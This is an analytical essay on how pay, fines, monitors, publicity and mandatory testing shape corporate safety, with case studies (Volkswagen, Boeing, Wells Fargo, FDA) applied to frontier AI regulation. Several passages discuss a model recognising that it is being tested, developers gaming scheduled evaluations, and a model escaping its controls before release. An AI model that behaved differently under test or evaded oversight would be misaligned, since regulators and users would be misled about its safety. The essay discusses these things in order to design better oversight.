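Companies can also reward managers for safety rather than penalize them for lapses. Microsoft did so in 2024, after a federal review board blamed avoidable errors at the company for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity.

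Because of the bonus, the board considers security whenever it sets pay. But Microsoft's top executives receive most of their pay in shares, which gives them a much larger competing incentive. No public evidence seems to isolate the bonus's effect. Such evidence would be hard to produce because Microsoft reorganized its security work at the same time, so a later fall in breaches would not show that the bonus had caused it.

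If the board ties a security bonus to having few reported incidents, a manager can earn it by discouraging reports. A bonus for passing known safety tests would likewise reward tuning a model to those tests. A bonus based on how quickly teams fix confirmed problems would be somewhat safer, provided someone else confirms the problems.

### Should evaluators receive cash instead of shares?

Since 2024, safety researchers have debated a narrower change, which is to replace share pay with the same amount of cash for employees who judge whether a model is safe to release. These employees have a conflict of interest because they receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Morse and colleagues' findings on general counsels lend the proposal some support, because share pay appeared to draw those gatekeepers away from watching for fraud.

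The main objection is that an evaluator who owns shares gives a more credible warning. Someone who holds $2 million in shares and expects a delay to lower the price by 10 percent gives up $200,000 by asking for the delay. Colleagues can see the sacrifice and infer that the evaluator is serious. They may also listen more readily to someone with the same financial stake than to someone they see as an outsider.

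Evaluators who own shares in the company can lose money by warning about a model, which discourages them from doing so. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators with shares might object to five of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones, while evaluators paid in cash might object to nine dangerous models and nine safe ones. If each warning leads to another two weeks of testing, paying in cash is better because the company finds nine dangerous models instead of five. Paying in shares is better if managers learn that half of the cash-paid evaluators' warnings are mistaken and begin to ignore them all.

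These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the choice depends on what happens after a warning. Supporters of cash reply that a company should act on the evidence and on rules it set in advance, regardless of how much the evaluator stood to lose. The objectors answer that real companies don't work that way, though some of them still favor cash because of how developers operate now.

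A developer could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares. One estimate from the debate is that an engineer or researcher at a large developer earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing those shares with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year for 1,000 such employees, but only $30 million for 50 evaluators. Paying in shares also has a cost, because it dilutes the other shareholders.

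Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people who run the tests often can't stop a release, and the executives who can stop it hold far more shares. Paying the testers in cash would make their reports more independent, but the executives would still have the same conflict of interest when deciding whether to release. Evaluators who joined years ago would also keep the shares they already own unless the company bought them back. Specialists who moved between evaluation and ordinary research would have to change pay schemes each time, which might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

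No frontier developer appears to have disclosed cash-only pay for evaluators, or a bonus that depends on the results of a model's safety tests. Job advertisements in 2024 indicated that safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI received equity like their colleagues. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made its equity much easier to sell. As the restrictions on sales expire, evaluators there who want to remove the conflict of interest can increasingly do so by selling their shares, without the company's help.

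## Studies of penalties and repeat misconduct

When authorities catch a company breaking the law, they usually punish the company rather than its managers. The penalty may deter other companies without changing the one that pays it. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) begins with the Californian utility PG&E, whose gas pipeline exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of several felonies, and the court fined it $3 million, the most the statute allowed, and put it on five years' probation under a monitor. Less than two years later, PG&E's power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people.

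The fine equaled the maximum for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act. The fire, by contrast, left PG&E with an estimated $30 billion in liabilities and drove it into bankruptcy protection. But the fire began in the electricity business and the explosion in the gas business, so it is hard to know what a larger fine would have changed. Researchers have to examine many sanctioned companies to find out whether they generally improve.

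### How many companies offend again

The American government publishes yearly figures for robbery and assault but none for corporate crime. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the published version of their draft, therefore used three substitutes: banks' reports of suspicious activity by their own insiders, customers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission. All three rose during the 2010s, with mortgage complaints the main exception.

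Reports can rise without any increase in crime. Whistleblowers can earn 10 to 30 percent of what the commission recovers in a large case, and news of big awards brings in more tips. Lund and Sarin acknowledge this but argue that better reporting alone would have raised every category, including mortgages. In one of their own examples, however, complaints followed publicity rather than the misconduct itself. Credit card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in late 2016, just after the public learned that the bank's staff had been opening fake accounts, most of which dated from 2011 to 2015. A rising count of incident reports under the new AI laws may likewise mean only that developers have learned what to report.

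Lund and Sarin have firmer data on repeat misconduct, which legal writers call corporate recidivism. They counted a public company as a repeat offender if federal prosecutors brought more than one case against it between 2001 and 2018. After merging cases about the same wrongdoing, they had 348 prosecutions of 272 parent companies, 51 of which were repeat offenders.

| | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
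|---|---|---|
| Companies | 221 | 51 |
| Average fine | $122 million | $256 million |
| Fine as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Fine as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

The repeat offenders paid twice as much in dollars but far less relative to their size. Their fines fell as a share of assets after the first offense, and prosecutors were less likely to require a monitor or a compliance audit in later cases. Lund and Sarin conclude that for the largest companies a fine is a cost of doing business.

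In September 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco of the US Justice Department said that between 10 and 20 percent of large corporate criminal resolutions, meaning convictions and settlements, had involved repeat offenders. She told prosecutors to give less weight to old violations and to avoid offering the same company repeated lenient settlements.

Many of those settlements are deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend charges while a company pays, reforms and commits no new offense. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors make a similar bargain without filing charges. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal action after signing one of these agreements. For 12 of them, the new action came before an earlier agreement had expired. Twenty-four of the 38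 received at least one further agreement.

Claypool found that the department had punished a company for breaking its promise in only seven of 535 agreements since 1992. It extended the agreement in four cases and prosecuted in three. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb pleaded guilty to a new crime four days before its agreement ended, but the prosecutor let the agreement expire, saying the company had "cured that breach" by dismissing executives and reforming itself.

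### What the counts leave out

The measured rate of repeat misconduct depends on what is counted. In Lund and Sarin's data, 19 percent of the companies were repeat offenders, but they accounted for 127 of the 348 prosecutions, or 36 percent. Excluding each repeat offender's first case leaves 76 prosecutions, or 22 percent of the total, which is close to the top of the Justice Department's range. All three percentages are correct, so a writer can make the problem look larger or smaller by choosing among them.

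Claypool's 38 companies signed 78 of the 535 agreements. If each of the other 457 went to a different company, about 8 percent of the companies that signed an agreement were repeat offenders. The 535 agreements include 81 with Swiss banks under a single tax program, and without them the share is about 9 percent. Claypool searched a public registry for repeat offenders rather than drawing a random sample, so the list is more useful for finding examples of repeat misconduct than for estimating how common it is. It also includes some doubtful cases, such as Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose later conviction the Supreme Court overturned, and Stryker, a medical device maker that signed one of its agreements over wrongdoing at a subsidiary it did not own at the time.

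Large companies would dominate any such list even if they behaved no worse than small ones. Suppose that every company faces an average of one prosecution per 100,000 employees over 18 years, purely by chance. A company with 200,000 employees would average two prosecutions, and one with 2,000 would average 0.02. Of the large companies prosecuted at least once, 69 percent would be prosecuted again within the period, compared with 1 percent of the small ones. Prosecutors may also prefer famous defendants, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge.

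The gap in relative fines is probably real but smaller than it looks. The percentages appear to be averages across companies, so a few tiny companies can distort them. If nine companies pay 1 percent of their assets and a tenth, nearly bankrupt, pays 160 percent, the average is about 17 percent. Assets are also a poor measure for banks, whose loans are very large relative to their profits. When fines are compared with revenue instead, the gap shrinks from about 77 times to 35 times. Small companies may also have committed worse crimes for their size, though Lund and Sarin think this is unlikely.

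A company's second sanction may also be for conduct that predates its first. Lund and Sarin cite the bank HSBC, which settled a money-laundering case in 2012, a currency-trading case in 2018 and a tax case in 2019, as an example of penalties that failed to deter. But according to the Justice Department's announcements, the currency trades took place in 2010 and 2011, and the tax scheme ran from 2000 to 2010, so the 2012 settlement could not have deterred either. A useful test of deterrence has to date each violation by when it happened.

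### Companies followed over decades

Studies that track companies for many years avoid some of these problems. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies with at least five years of data each, mostly on large American companies. The earliest, by the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, covered 70 corporations for an average of 45 years and found that most had broken the law at least once. Across the studies, many companies offend occasionally, some never do, and others offend chronically.

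Most studies that examined company size found that larger companies were more likely to offend. But in one study of manufacturers, the result changed when the researchers counted violations as a rate, and a study of coal companies found no link. The results on age also conflict. Companies that were young at their first environmental offense were more likely to offend again, while two studies of financial misconduct found no effect of age after controlling for the companies' complexity. This is too little evidence to predict how young companies such as Anthropic and xAI would respond to a penalty.

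Kluin and colleagues also point out that regulators who find a serious violation usually return to check whether the company has fixed it, and may find more violations on the second visit. Some recorded repeat misconduct therefore results from closer inspection. A frontier developer that reported an incident would probably attract the same attention and then look worse than a rival that had kept quiet about one.

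This pattern is a reason for regulators to concentrate on the few chronic offenders rather than punish everyone more harshly. The review does not show which sanctions stop them, because most of the studies examined the causes of corporate crime rather than the effect of a particular penalty.

### Agreements compared with convictions

Critics of deferred prosecution agreements assume that a conviction would change companies more. Shirley (2023) tested this in *Crime and Punishment* using 212 federal cases against American public companies. Of these, 127 ended in a deferred or non-prosecution agreement and 85 in a guilty plea. Where possible, she dated each crime by the year it was committed, which avoids the HSBC problem.

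The yearly likelihood of conduct that led to a federal prosecution fell by 14 percentage points after an agreement but did not fall after a guilty plea, a statistically significant difference. An agreement usually obliges a company to rebuild its compliance program and accept supervision, while a guilty plea usually closes the case. The extra obligations can be expensive. Walmart paid $137 million under its 2019 bribery settlement but said its investigations and compliance improvements cost more than $900 million.

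Shirley also found that companies were about 7 percentage points more likely to break ordinary regulations after an agreement. The paper's abstract contrasts this with companies that pleaded guilty, but the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. Among financial crimes alone, the two kinds of settlement also had similar results for later prosecutions.

That last result suggests that the type of crime may explain much of the main finding. Prosecutors settled 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases by agreement, but obtained guilty pleas in 30 of 34 environmental cases. A chemical plant that pollutes and a head office that pays bribes may differ in how often they offend, however their cases are resolved. Every company in the sample had also committed a crime before its first prosecution, so some decline in offending was likely afterwards, and the decline would be steeper for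 schemes that had lasted for years. Shirley describes her results as associations. They cast doubt on the claim that agreements are worse than convictions, but they do not establish that agreements work.

For AI, the terms of a settlement probably matter more than its legal label. A state that caught a developer breaking its own safety framework could collect $1 million and close the case, or it could negotiate changes to how the developer tests its models and keep checking that the developer has made them. Shirley's results give some support to the second approach.

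### Monitors and what happens after they leave

Some agreements also require a monitor, an outsider who works inside the company, investigates what went wrong and recommends changes. The company pays the monitor, but the government has to approve the choice. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with public companies between 2001 and 2019, a third of which required a monitor.

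Companies with a monitor committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than companies with an agreement but no monitor. Violations returned to their earlier level once the monitor left.

Prosecutors tend to require monitors after more serious offenses, and less often when a company has reported itself. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared companies with similar records, boards and settlement terms, and the result held. The use of monitors also rose and fell with the administration in office, for reasons that had little to do with the companies, which makes it less likely that differences between companies explain the result. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected companies with monitors as often as the others, which suggests that they did not look more law-abiding simply because regulators went easy on them.

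The return to old habits is evidence that the monitor caused the improvement, since a lasting change in management would not have ended when the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues tried to find out how the improvement happened by analyzing the unscripted parts of executives' calls with investors. Language associated with ethics and compliance became more common while the monitor was in place and less common afterward. Talk on investor calls is weak evidence of what a company's staff believe, but the changes in language coincided with the changes in violations.

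The effect is also modest in absolute terms. The average company had 46 violations over the sample period, and Gallo and colleagues calculate that their percentage reductions amount to 8 to 12 fewer violations. But if those violations were spread evenly over 19 years, a monitor who stayed for three years would have prevented only one or two.

Monitors cost companies roughly 2 percent of net income. Once they had a monitor, companies also filed fewer and less valuable patents, and this decline continued after the monitor left. The improvement in compliance was only temporary, so for most industries the harm to innovation outweighs the benefit. The tradeoff is harder to judge for frontier AI, because slower research might delay both dangerous abilities and safeguards.

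Monitors who had done the job before, or who stayed longer, made longer-lasting changes to how executives talked about compliance. This favors the permanent on-site auditors that California is studying over temporary monitors who arrive after a scandal. A developer could not simply wait for a permanent auditor to leave, but the risk that an auditor grows too close to the company increases with time.

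### Publicity

Publicizing violations costs the government almost nothing. In 2009, the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of around $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming*, a paper by the economist Matthew Johnson published in the American Economic Review in 2020, compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. Both groups had committed similar violations, but only those above the cutoff were likely to be named in a press release.

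Johnson studied other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of the named company. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations there, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. The effect is large, and the cutoff makes the causal claim stronger than any in the studies of settlements. However, because the result concerns neighboring workplaces, it shows that publicity deters others but provides much less evidence on whether the offender reforms.

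Employers seem to have improved safety mainly because they feared how their own workers would react. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby may demand better conditions or leave.

AI developers also depend on staff whom rivals are eager to hire, so a report that a developer had hidden a test result could lead researchers to leave. But the local employers in Johnson's study may have learned of the violation only from the press release, whereas the few frontier developers watch one another closely and the news media cover them daily. An official announcement would therefore add most when it revealed something only the regulator knew, such as a discrepancy between a system card and the developer's internal records.

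### Penalties that rise with each violation

The American government treats repeat violators of its air pollution rules much more severely than first-time ones. A plant with serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves its problems. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the value of this approach in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (American Economic Review, 2020). They fitted a model to enforcement records in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing that another violation could make it a high priority violator.

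In simulations, treating all violations alike while keeping total fines constant raised pollution damage by 164 percent. This figure depends on the model, since nobody has tested it by abolishing higher penalties for repeat violations.

A hypothetical example shows why escalating fines can work better than a flat fine. A plant will exceed its pollution limit every year for five years unless it buys equipment for $300,000. A flat fine of $50,000 per violation totals $250,000, so the plant pays the fines and keeps polluting. If the fine is $10,000 for the first violation, $40,000 for the second and $160,000 for each one after that, the total is $530,000, and the plant buys the equipment. A flat fine of $106,000 would have the same effect on this plant, but a careful plant that had a single accident would also pay $106,000, instead of the $10,000 it would pay under the escalating fines.

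Escalation therefore suits violations that honest companies sometimes commit by mistake, such as a late incident report. New York's RAISE Act sets a higher maximum fine for later violations. The principle is sound, but the fines are too small to matter to a developer as large as Anthropic. Escalation also requires authorities to take earlier violations into account when they set a fine. In Lund and Sarin's data, later fines were instead smaller relative to the company's assets.

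### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's fines accumulated without ending the bank's problems. For years it pressed branch staff to sell as many products as possible to each customer, with the slogan "Eight is great." Employees who could not meet their targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Lund and Sarin put the number at up to two million between 2011 and 2015. Complaints about sales practices reached the chief executive's office, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 low-level employees.

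The fake accounts earned very little in fees. They benefited the bank mainly by raising the number of products per customer, which it reported to investors as evidence that it could keep growing. A fine based on the money taken from customers would not have covered most of what the bank stood to gain.

| Date | Action against Wells Fargo |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles over the fake accounts |
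| February 2018 | The Federal Reserve caps the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion |
| April 2018 | $1 billion to two federal regulators over car insurance and mortgage fees |
| February 2020 | $3 billion to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, with a deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2022 | $3.7 billion, including about $2 billion for customers, over car loans, mortgages and bank accounts |
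| June 2025 | The Federal Reserve removes the cap |

Wells Fargo earned about $22 billion in 2016, so the first settlement cost it about three days' profit. The $1 billion settlement of 2018 was less than 0.1 percent of the bank's assets, though newspapers treated it as severe.

Unlike a fine, the Federal Reserve's order of February 2018 barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had improved its board's oversight and its control of risk, and an outside review had confirmed the changes. The bank could still lend and take deposits. Its shares fell about 9 percent on the next trading day, when the wider market fell about 4 percent. Lund and Sarin note that share prices tend to rise when a company's fine is announced, presumably because the uncertainty is over.

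A fine takes away money the company has already made. After the company pays, the next sale is worth as much as before, and the only financial reason to reform is the expected penalty for getting caught again. Until the company fixes the problem, a cap prevents the growth that the sales targets were meant to produce.

Suppose a bank would have to spend $2 billion to repair its controls, and otherwise faces a 50 percent chance of another $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $500 million, so the repair costs more than it saves. If a cap costs the bank $1 billion a year and ends only after the repair, the repair pays for itself if it ends the cap more than two years sooner. To set the right penalty, the regulator doesn't need to know how much the bank gained from the misconduct or how likely the next case is to be detected.

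The real cost was probably higher. While Wells Fargo's assets stayed flat, those of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo would have been $500 billion larger without the cap, and each $100 of assets earned $1 a year, the cap was costing it $5 billion a year in earnings by then, more than any of its fines.

The bank had abolished its branch sales targets in 2016, before the cap was imposed, so the cap was not what ended the fake accounts. Some of the other abuses behind the 2022 settlement continued after the cap began in 2018. The bank changed chief executives twice between 2016 and 2019 and worked under several other orders, so nobody can say how much of the eventual reform the cap produced. The cap lasted more than seven years and restricted useful business as well. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to loosen it so that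 the bank could make emergency loans to small companies during the pandemic.

### What a growth cap would look like for AI

For a frontier developer, the equivalent of a growth cap would be a halt to new releases, or to training runs above a set size, until an outside examiner confirmed that the developer had fixed a specified failure. Existing models could stay on sale, as Wells Fargo's existing accounts stayed open, but the developer would lose the growth that had made skipping the test worthwhile.

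In October 2026, Anthropic's monthly revenue grew by about $830 million. If half of that growth depended on new models, a one-month halt would reduce revenue in each later month by roughly $415 million. A developer that had skipped a four-week test to launch early would lose more than its head start. It would also have a strong incentive to finish the repair quickly, whereas a company that contests a fine can profit from delay.

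A halt to releases is easier to enforce than a halt to training, because everyone can see whether a model is on sale. But the developer could still build and use more capable models internally, and a model could escape its controls before release. A halt to training would address that risk, but inspectors would have to verify how the developer was using its computers, and the halt would need exceptions for the training needed to make existing models safer.

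Time also matters more in AI than in banking. Wells Fargo could stand still for seven years and remain one of the largest American banks, while a frontier developer that stood still for one could lose most of its customers and still owe its suppliers for computing power. The threat of a halt is therefore stronger, but regulators may hesitate to carry it out. Claypool recounts that congressional committee staff found that senior Justice Department officials declined to prosecute HSBC because they feared a "global financial disaster." A regulator might be just as reluctant to stop a developer whose models run in hospitals and government offices. Short halts with published conditions for lifting them would be easier to impose than an open-ended one, so the threat would be more believable.

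The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to this, but it applies to models already on the market. Whoever holds the power, its trigger would need to be chosen carefully, because an automatic halt after a bad test result would give developers a strong reason to test less or choose easier tests. If the halt instead followed from skipping a required test, concealing its result or releasing a model in breach of the developer's own framework, an honest developer could report a bad result and keep working on the problem.

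## Mandatory testing in cars, aircraft and medicines

A company that cannot sell a product until it passes a test has a strong reason to make the product safe, but also to cheat. Makers of cars, aircraft and medicines have worked under that pressure for decades, because American agencies can refuse them permission to sell. When testing in these industries has failed, sometimes the manufacturer compromised the test, and in other cases the tester, a local government or possibly the regulator did.

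### Diesel cars that recognized the test

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were becoming stricter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realized that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they used software to cheat on the emissions test.

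Regulators tested cars indoors on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Each test followed a published pattern of speeds, which Volkswagen's software detected. The software ran the pollution controls properly during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added these changes to existing cars through an update, which it told regulators would improve durability and emissions.

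Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, which were far higher than in the official test. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for 18 months. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators said they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

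Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, or about $34,000 per car in total. If cheating earned the company an extra $3,000 per car, then by Becker's rule it would have been profitable only with a chance of exposure below 9 percent. But a penalty deters only companies that expect it, and Volkswagen could hardly have foreseen such a large bill in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2017) describes the $4.3 billion as the largest penalty the American government had ever imposed on a carmaker.

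The settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it. An AI regulator would similarly need to compare test results with behavior in ordinary use if developers knew a test's contents in advance, or if a model could detect that it was being tested. If a model refused 99 percent of the dangerous requests in a published test but only 85 percent of new ones that an inspector sent from an ordinary customer account, the published score would be a poor guide to how the model responds to real customers.

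### Official fuel figures and fuel use on the road

Carmakers can also game a test without secret software. European rules set targets for carbon emissions based on laboratory results and gave carmakers some freedom in how they prepared and tested a car. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) examines the gap between those results and fuel use on the road.

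For 2014 models, the average gap between official and actual fuel consumption was more than 50 percent, according to a research brief by Reynaert and Sallee published with the Cato Institute. A car rated at 4 liters per 100 kilometers would therefore use more than 6. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false, so when the official figure fell by one liter, actual consumption fell by only about a third of a liter. They value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming that each ton of carbon does $40 of damage.

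The remaining 35 percent of the improvement was real, so a test can still do some good even when companies game it heavily, though some of that improvement might have happened without the policy.

Reynaert and Sallee found in their simulations that buyers usually gained from the gaming. Misleading ratings hurt them, but gaming also saved carmakers money, and the resulting price cuts usually more than made up for the harm. The lower prices did not compensate people who suffer from climate change. Customers of an AI developer that gamed a safety test could similarly benefit from a cheaper or earlier model while outsiders bore the extra risk, so a regulator should not rely on customers to complain.

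Competition may make such gaming worse. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* summarizes research that combined on-road emissions measurements with data on prices, standards and rival models. The research linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. Tsoy's model of AI supply chains predicted the opposite, but it dealt with accidents that cost the seller money. Drivers barely notice their own car's nitrogen oxides, so a cleaner engine wins few sales.

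### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives, and the company pays their salaries while they decide whether it has met federal rules.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how this arrangement worked for a model that crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgments come from one party, but they rest largely on internal emails, test records and interviews.

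Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo. One analyst estimated that developing a completely new plane would cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for fitting new engines to the 737, and Boeing chose the cheaper option. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics.

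Boeing also had a direct financial interest in one of the regulator's decisions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes false readings from that sensor triggered the software repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

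In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew of the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative approved of the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane and, within hours, obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign, though it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two steps.

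Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives that year. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Much of this conduct broke no rule. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and a draft FAA review between the two crashes concluded that the certification of MCAS had followed the regulations. Earlier penalties had also been small. In 2015 Boeing settled a series of cases about production quality and other failings for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The $12 million was about one-seventeenth of the smallest discount it might have owed Southwest.

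The Committee examined only Boeing's representatives, so its report cannot show how often delegation fails. Replacing the representatives with government employees would not solve every problem, because in several cases FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

AI regulation would have the same weakness if a regulator accepted safety findings from people whose careers depend on the developer. The regulator might have little choice, because so few qualified evaluators work outside the industry. But it could reduce the danger by requiring developers to hand over every serious test result, including those they consider unimportant, a requirement that would have covered the 10-second simulator test.

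A lighter procedure for updates would create another loophole. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as the twelfth variant of a 1967 design, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. An international panel later warned that this approach can miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft. AI developers also release many models as new versions of old ones. If a law required full tests only for "new" models, developers would have the same reason as Boeing's employees to avoid the word.

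### Garages that compete to pass cars

Some governments let private garages test whether cars already on the road meet emission limits. The driver chooses the garage, pays for the test and wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million such tests at more than 11,000 facilities.

Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Bennett and colleagues conclude that garages compete by being lenient, especially where rules prevent them from competing on price.

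A hypothetical garage expects to earn $30 a year from a driver for the next five years. If there is a 50% chance that the driver switches to a rival after the car fails its test, honestly failing the car costs the garage an average of $75. It costs the garage nothing if the driver has no rival within reach.

Newer and cleaner cars in areas with many garages could explain the higher pass rate there, but not why those garages lose more of the customers they fail. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found further signs of manipulation when a state tightened its limits. Immediately after the change, more than half of the cars that should have been at risk of failing under the new limits passed, although their owners had hardly had time to repair them.

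Competition would similarly corrupt AI audits if developers could choose among several auditors, as California's laws allow, and an auditor that reported failures lost clients. Losing a client would also hurt an auditor of frontier models more than it hurts a garage, since one of six large developers could make up a sixth of the auditor's possible market.

Instead of assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat reform, a government could have them compete for a contract to do all the audits in one area. That would keep some pressure on price and quality, but a developer that disliked a result could not switch to another auditor. The government would have to be willing to replace a poor auditor when the contract ended.

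### Pollution monitors with a public timetable

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if people know in advance when it will take place. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) explains that some American air monitors run daily, while others follow a predictable schedule, typically once every three, six or 12 days. A monitor on the six-day schedule leaves about 304 days a year unmeasured.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare days when monitors on the six-day schedule were on and off. The air was significantly worse when they were off, because pollution fell briefly on monitored days. The difference was especially clear in periods of high pollution, when a city was most at risk of breaking federal limits.

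Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. They had a reason to, because the EPA classifies an area that misses a standard as "nonattainment", which brings stricter rules for local industry. Asking residents to drive less on a particular day is legal, so this kind of gaming may not require anyone to break the law.

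Suppose the limit for a pollutant's annual average is 12 units. A city has 13 units on five days out of six and reduces the level to 11 on the sixth, the only day the monitor runs. The city complies because its official average is 11, although the air its residents breathe averages 12.7.

Pollution monitors also have unscheduled gaps. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a statistical method for detecting whether local governments skip measurements when they expect pollution to rise. The method is based on when monitors shut down, so missing data can be used as evidence.

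Testing AI on a fixed timetable becomes a problem if a model or its safeguards can change between tests. A developer can change a filter in minutes, while a factory needs time and money to alter its emissions. Because state laws focus on the release of a new model, a developer could use strict filters for the evaluation and loosen them a month later when customers complained about refused requests. It could also connect the model to new tools that gave it abilities the evaluators never tested.

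Tests on random dates, through ordinary customer accounts, would do for AI roughly what the satellites did for air pollution. They would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, but a regulator could require a permanent record of tests and safeguard changes for those models. It could then check whether gaps in the record tended to coincide with the most capable models or the worst results, much as Mu and colleagues check monitors.

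### Drug reviewers with a deadline

Slow testing of medicines can also lead to deaths, because patients wait longer for drugs that work. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. When it revised the law in 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

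Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forced the FDA to meet the deadlines, but Congress considered the agency's performance whenever it renewed the fees. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

That year Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports their results for 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 that the FDA approved within two months of the deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

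The FDA disputed the finding, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, and the researchers rechecked their data. Carpenter admitted that they had overlooked four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA had missed many too. Drugs approved near the deadline still had more problems in the corrected analysis, but the rate for the others rose to 5 percent of 226 drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

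The correction raised the number of drugs with problems in the comparison group from six or seven to about eleven. A result that depends on so few cases is sensitive to small errors, though the link did survive the correction. The deadline may also be only part of the cause. Reviewers probably finish simple cases early and take longest over drugs with worrying evidence, which would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The safety figures alone cannot rule this out. The study's strongest evidence against it would be a change in the timing of approvals after 1992, and the researchers did compare approvals going back to 1950.

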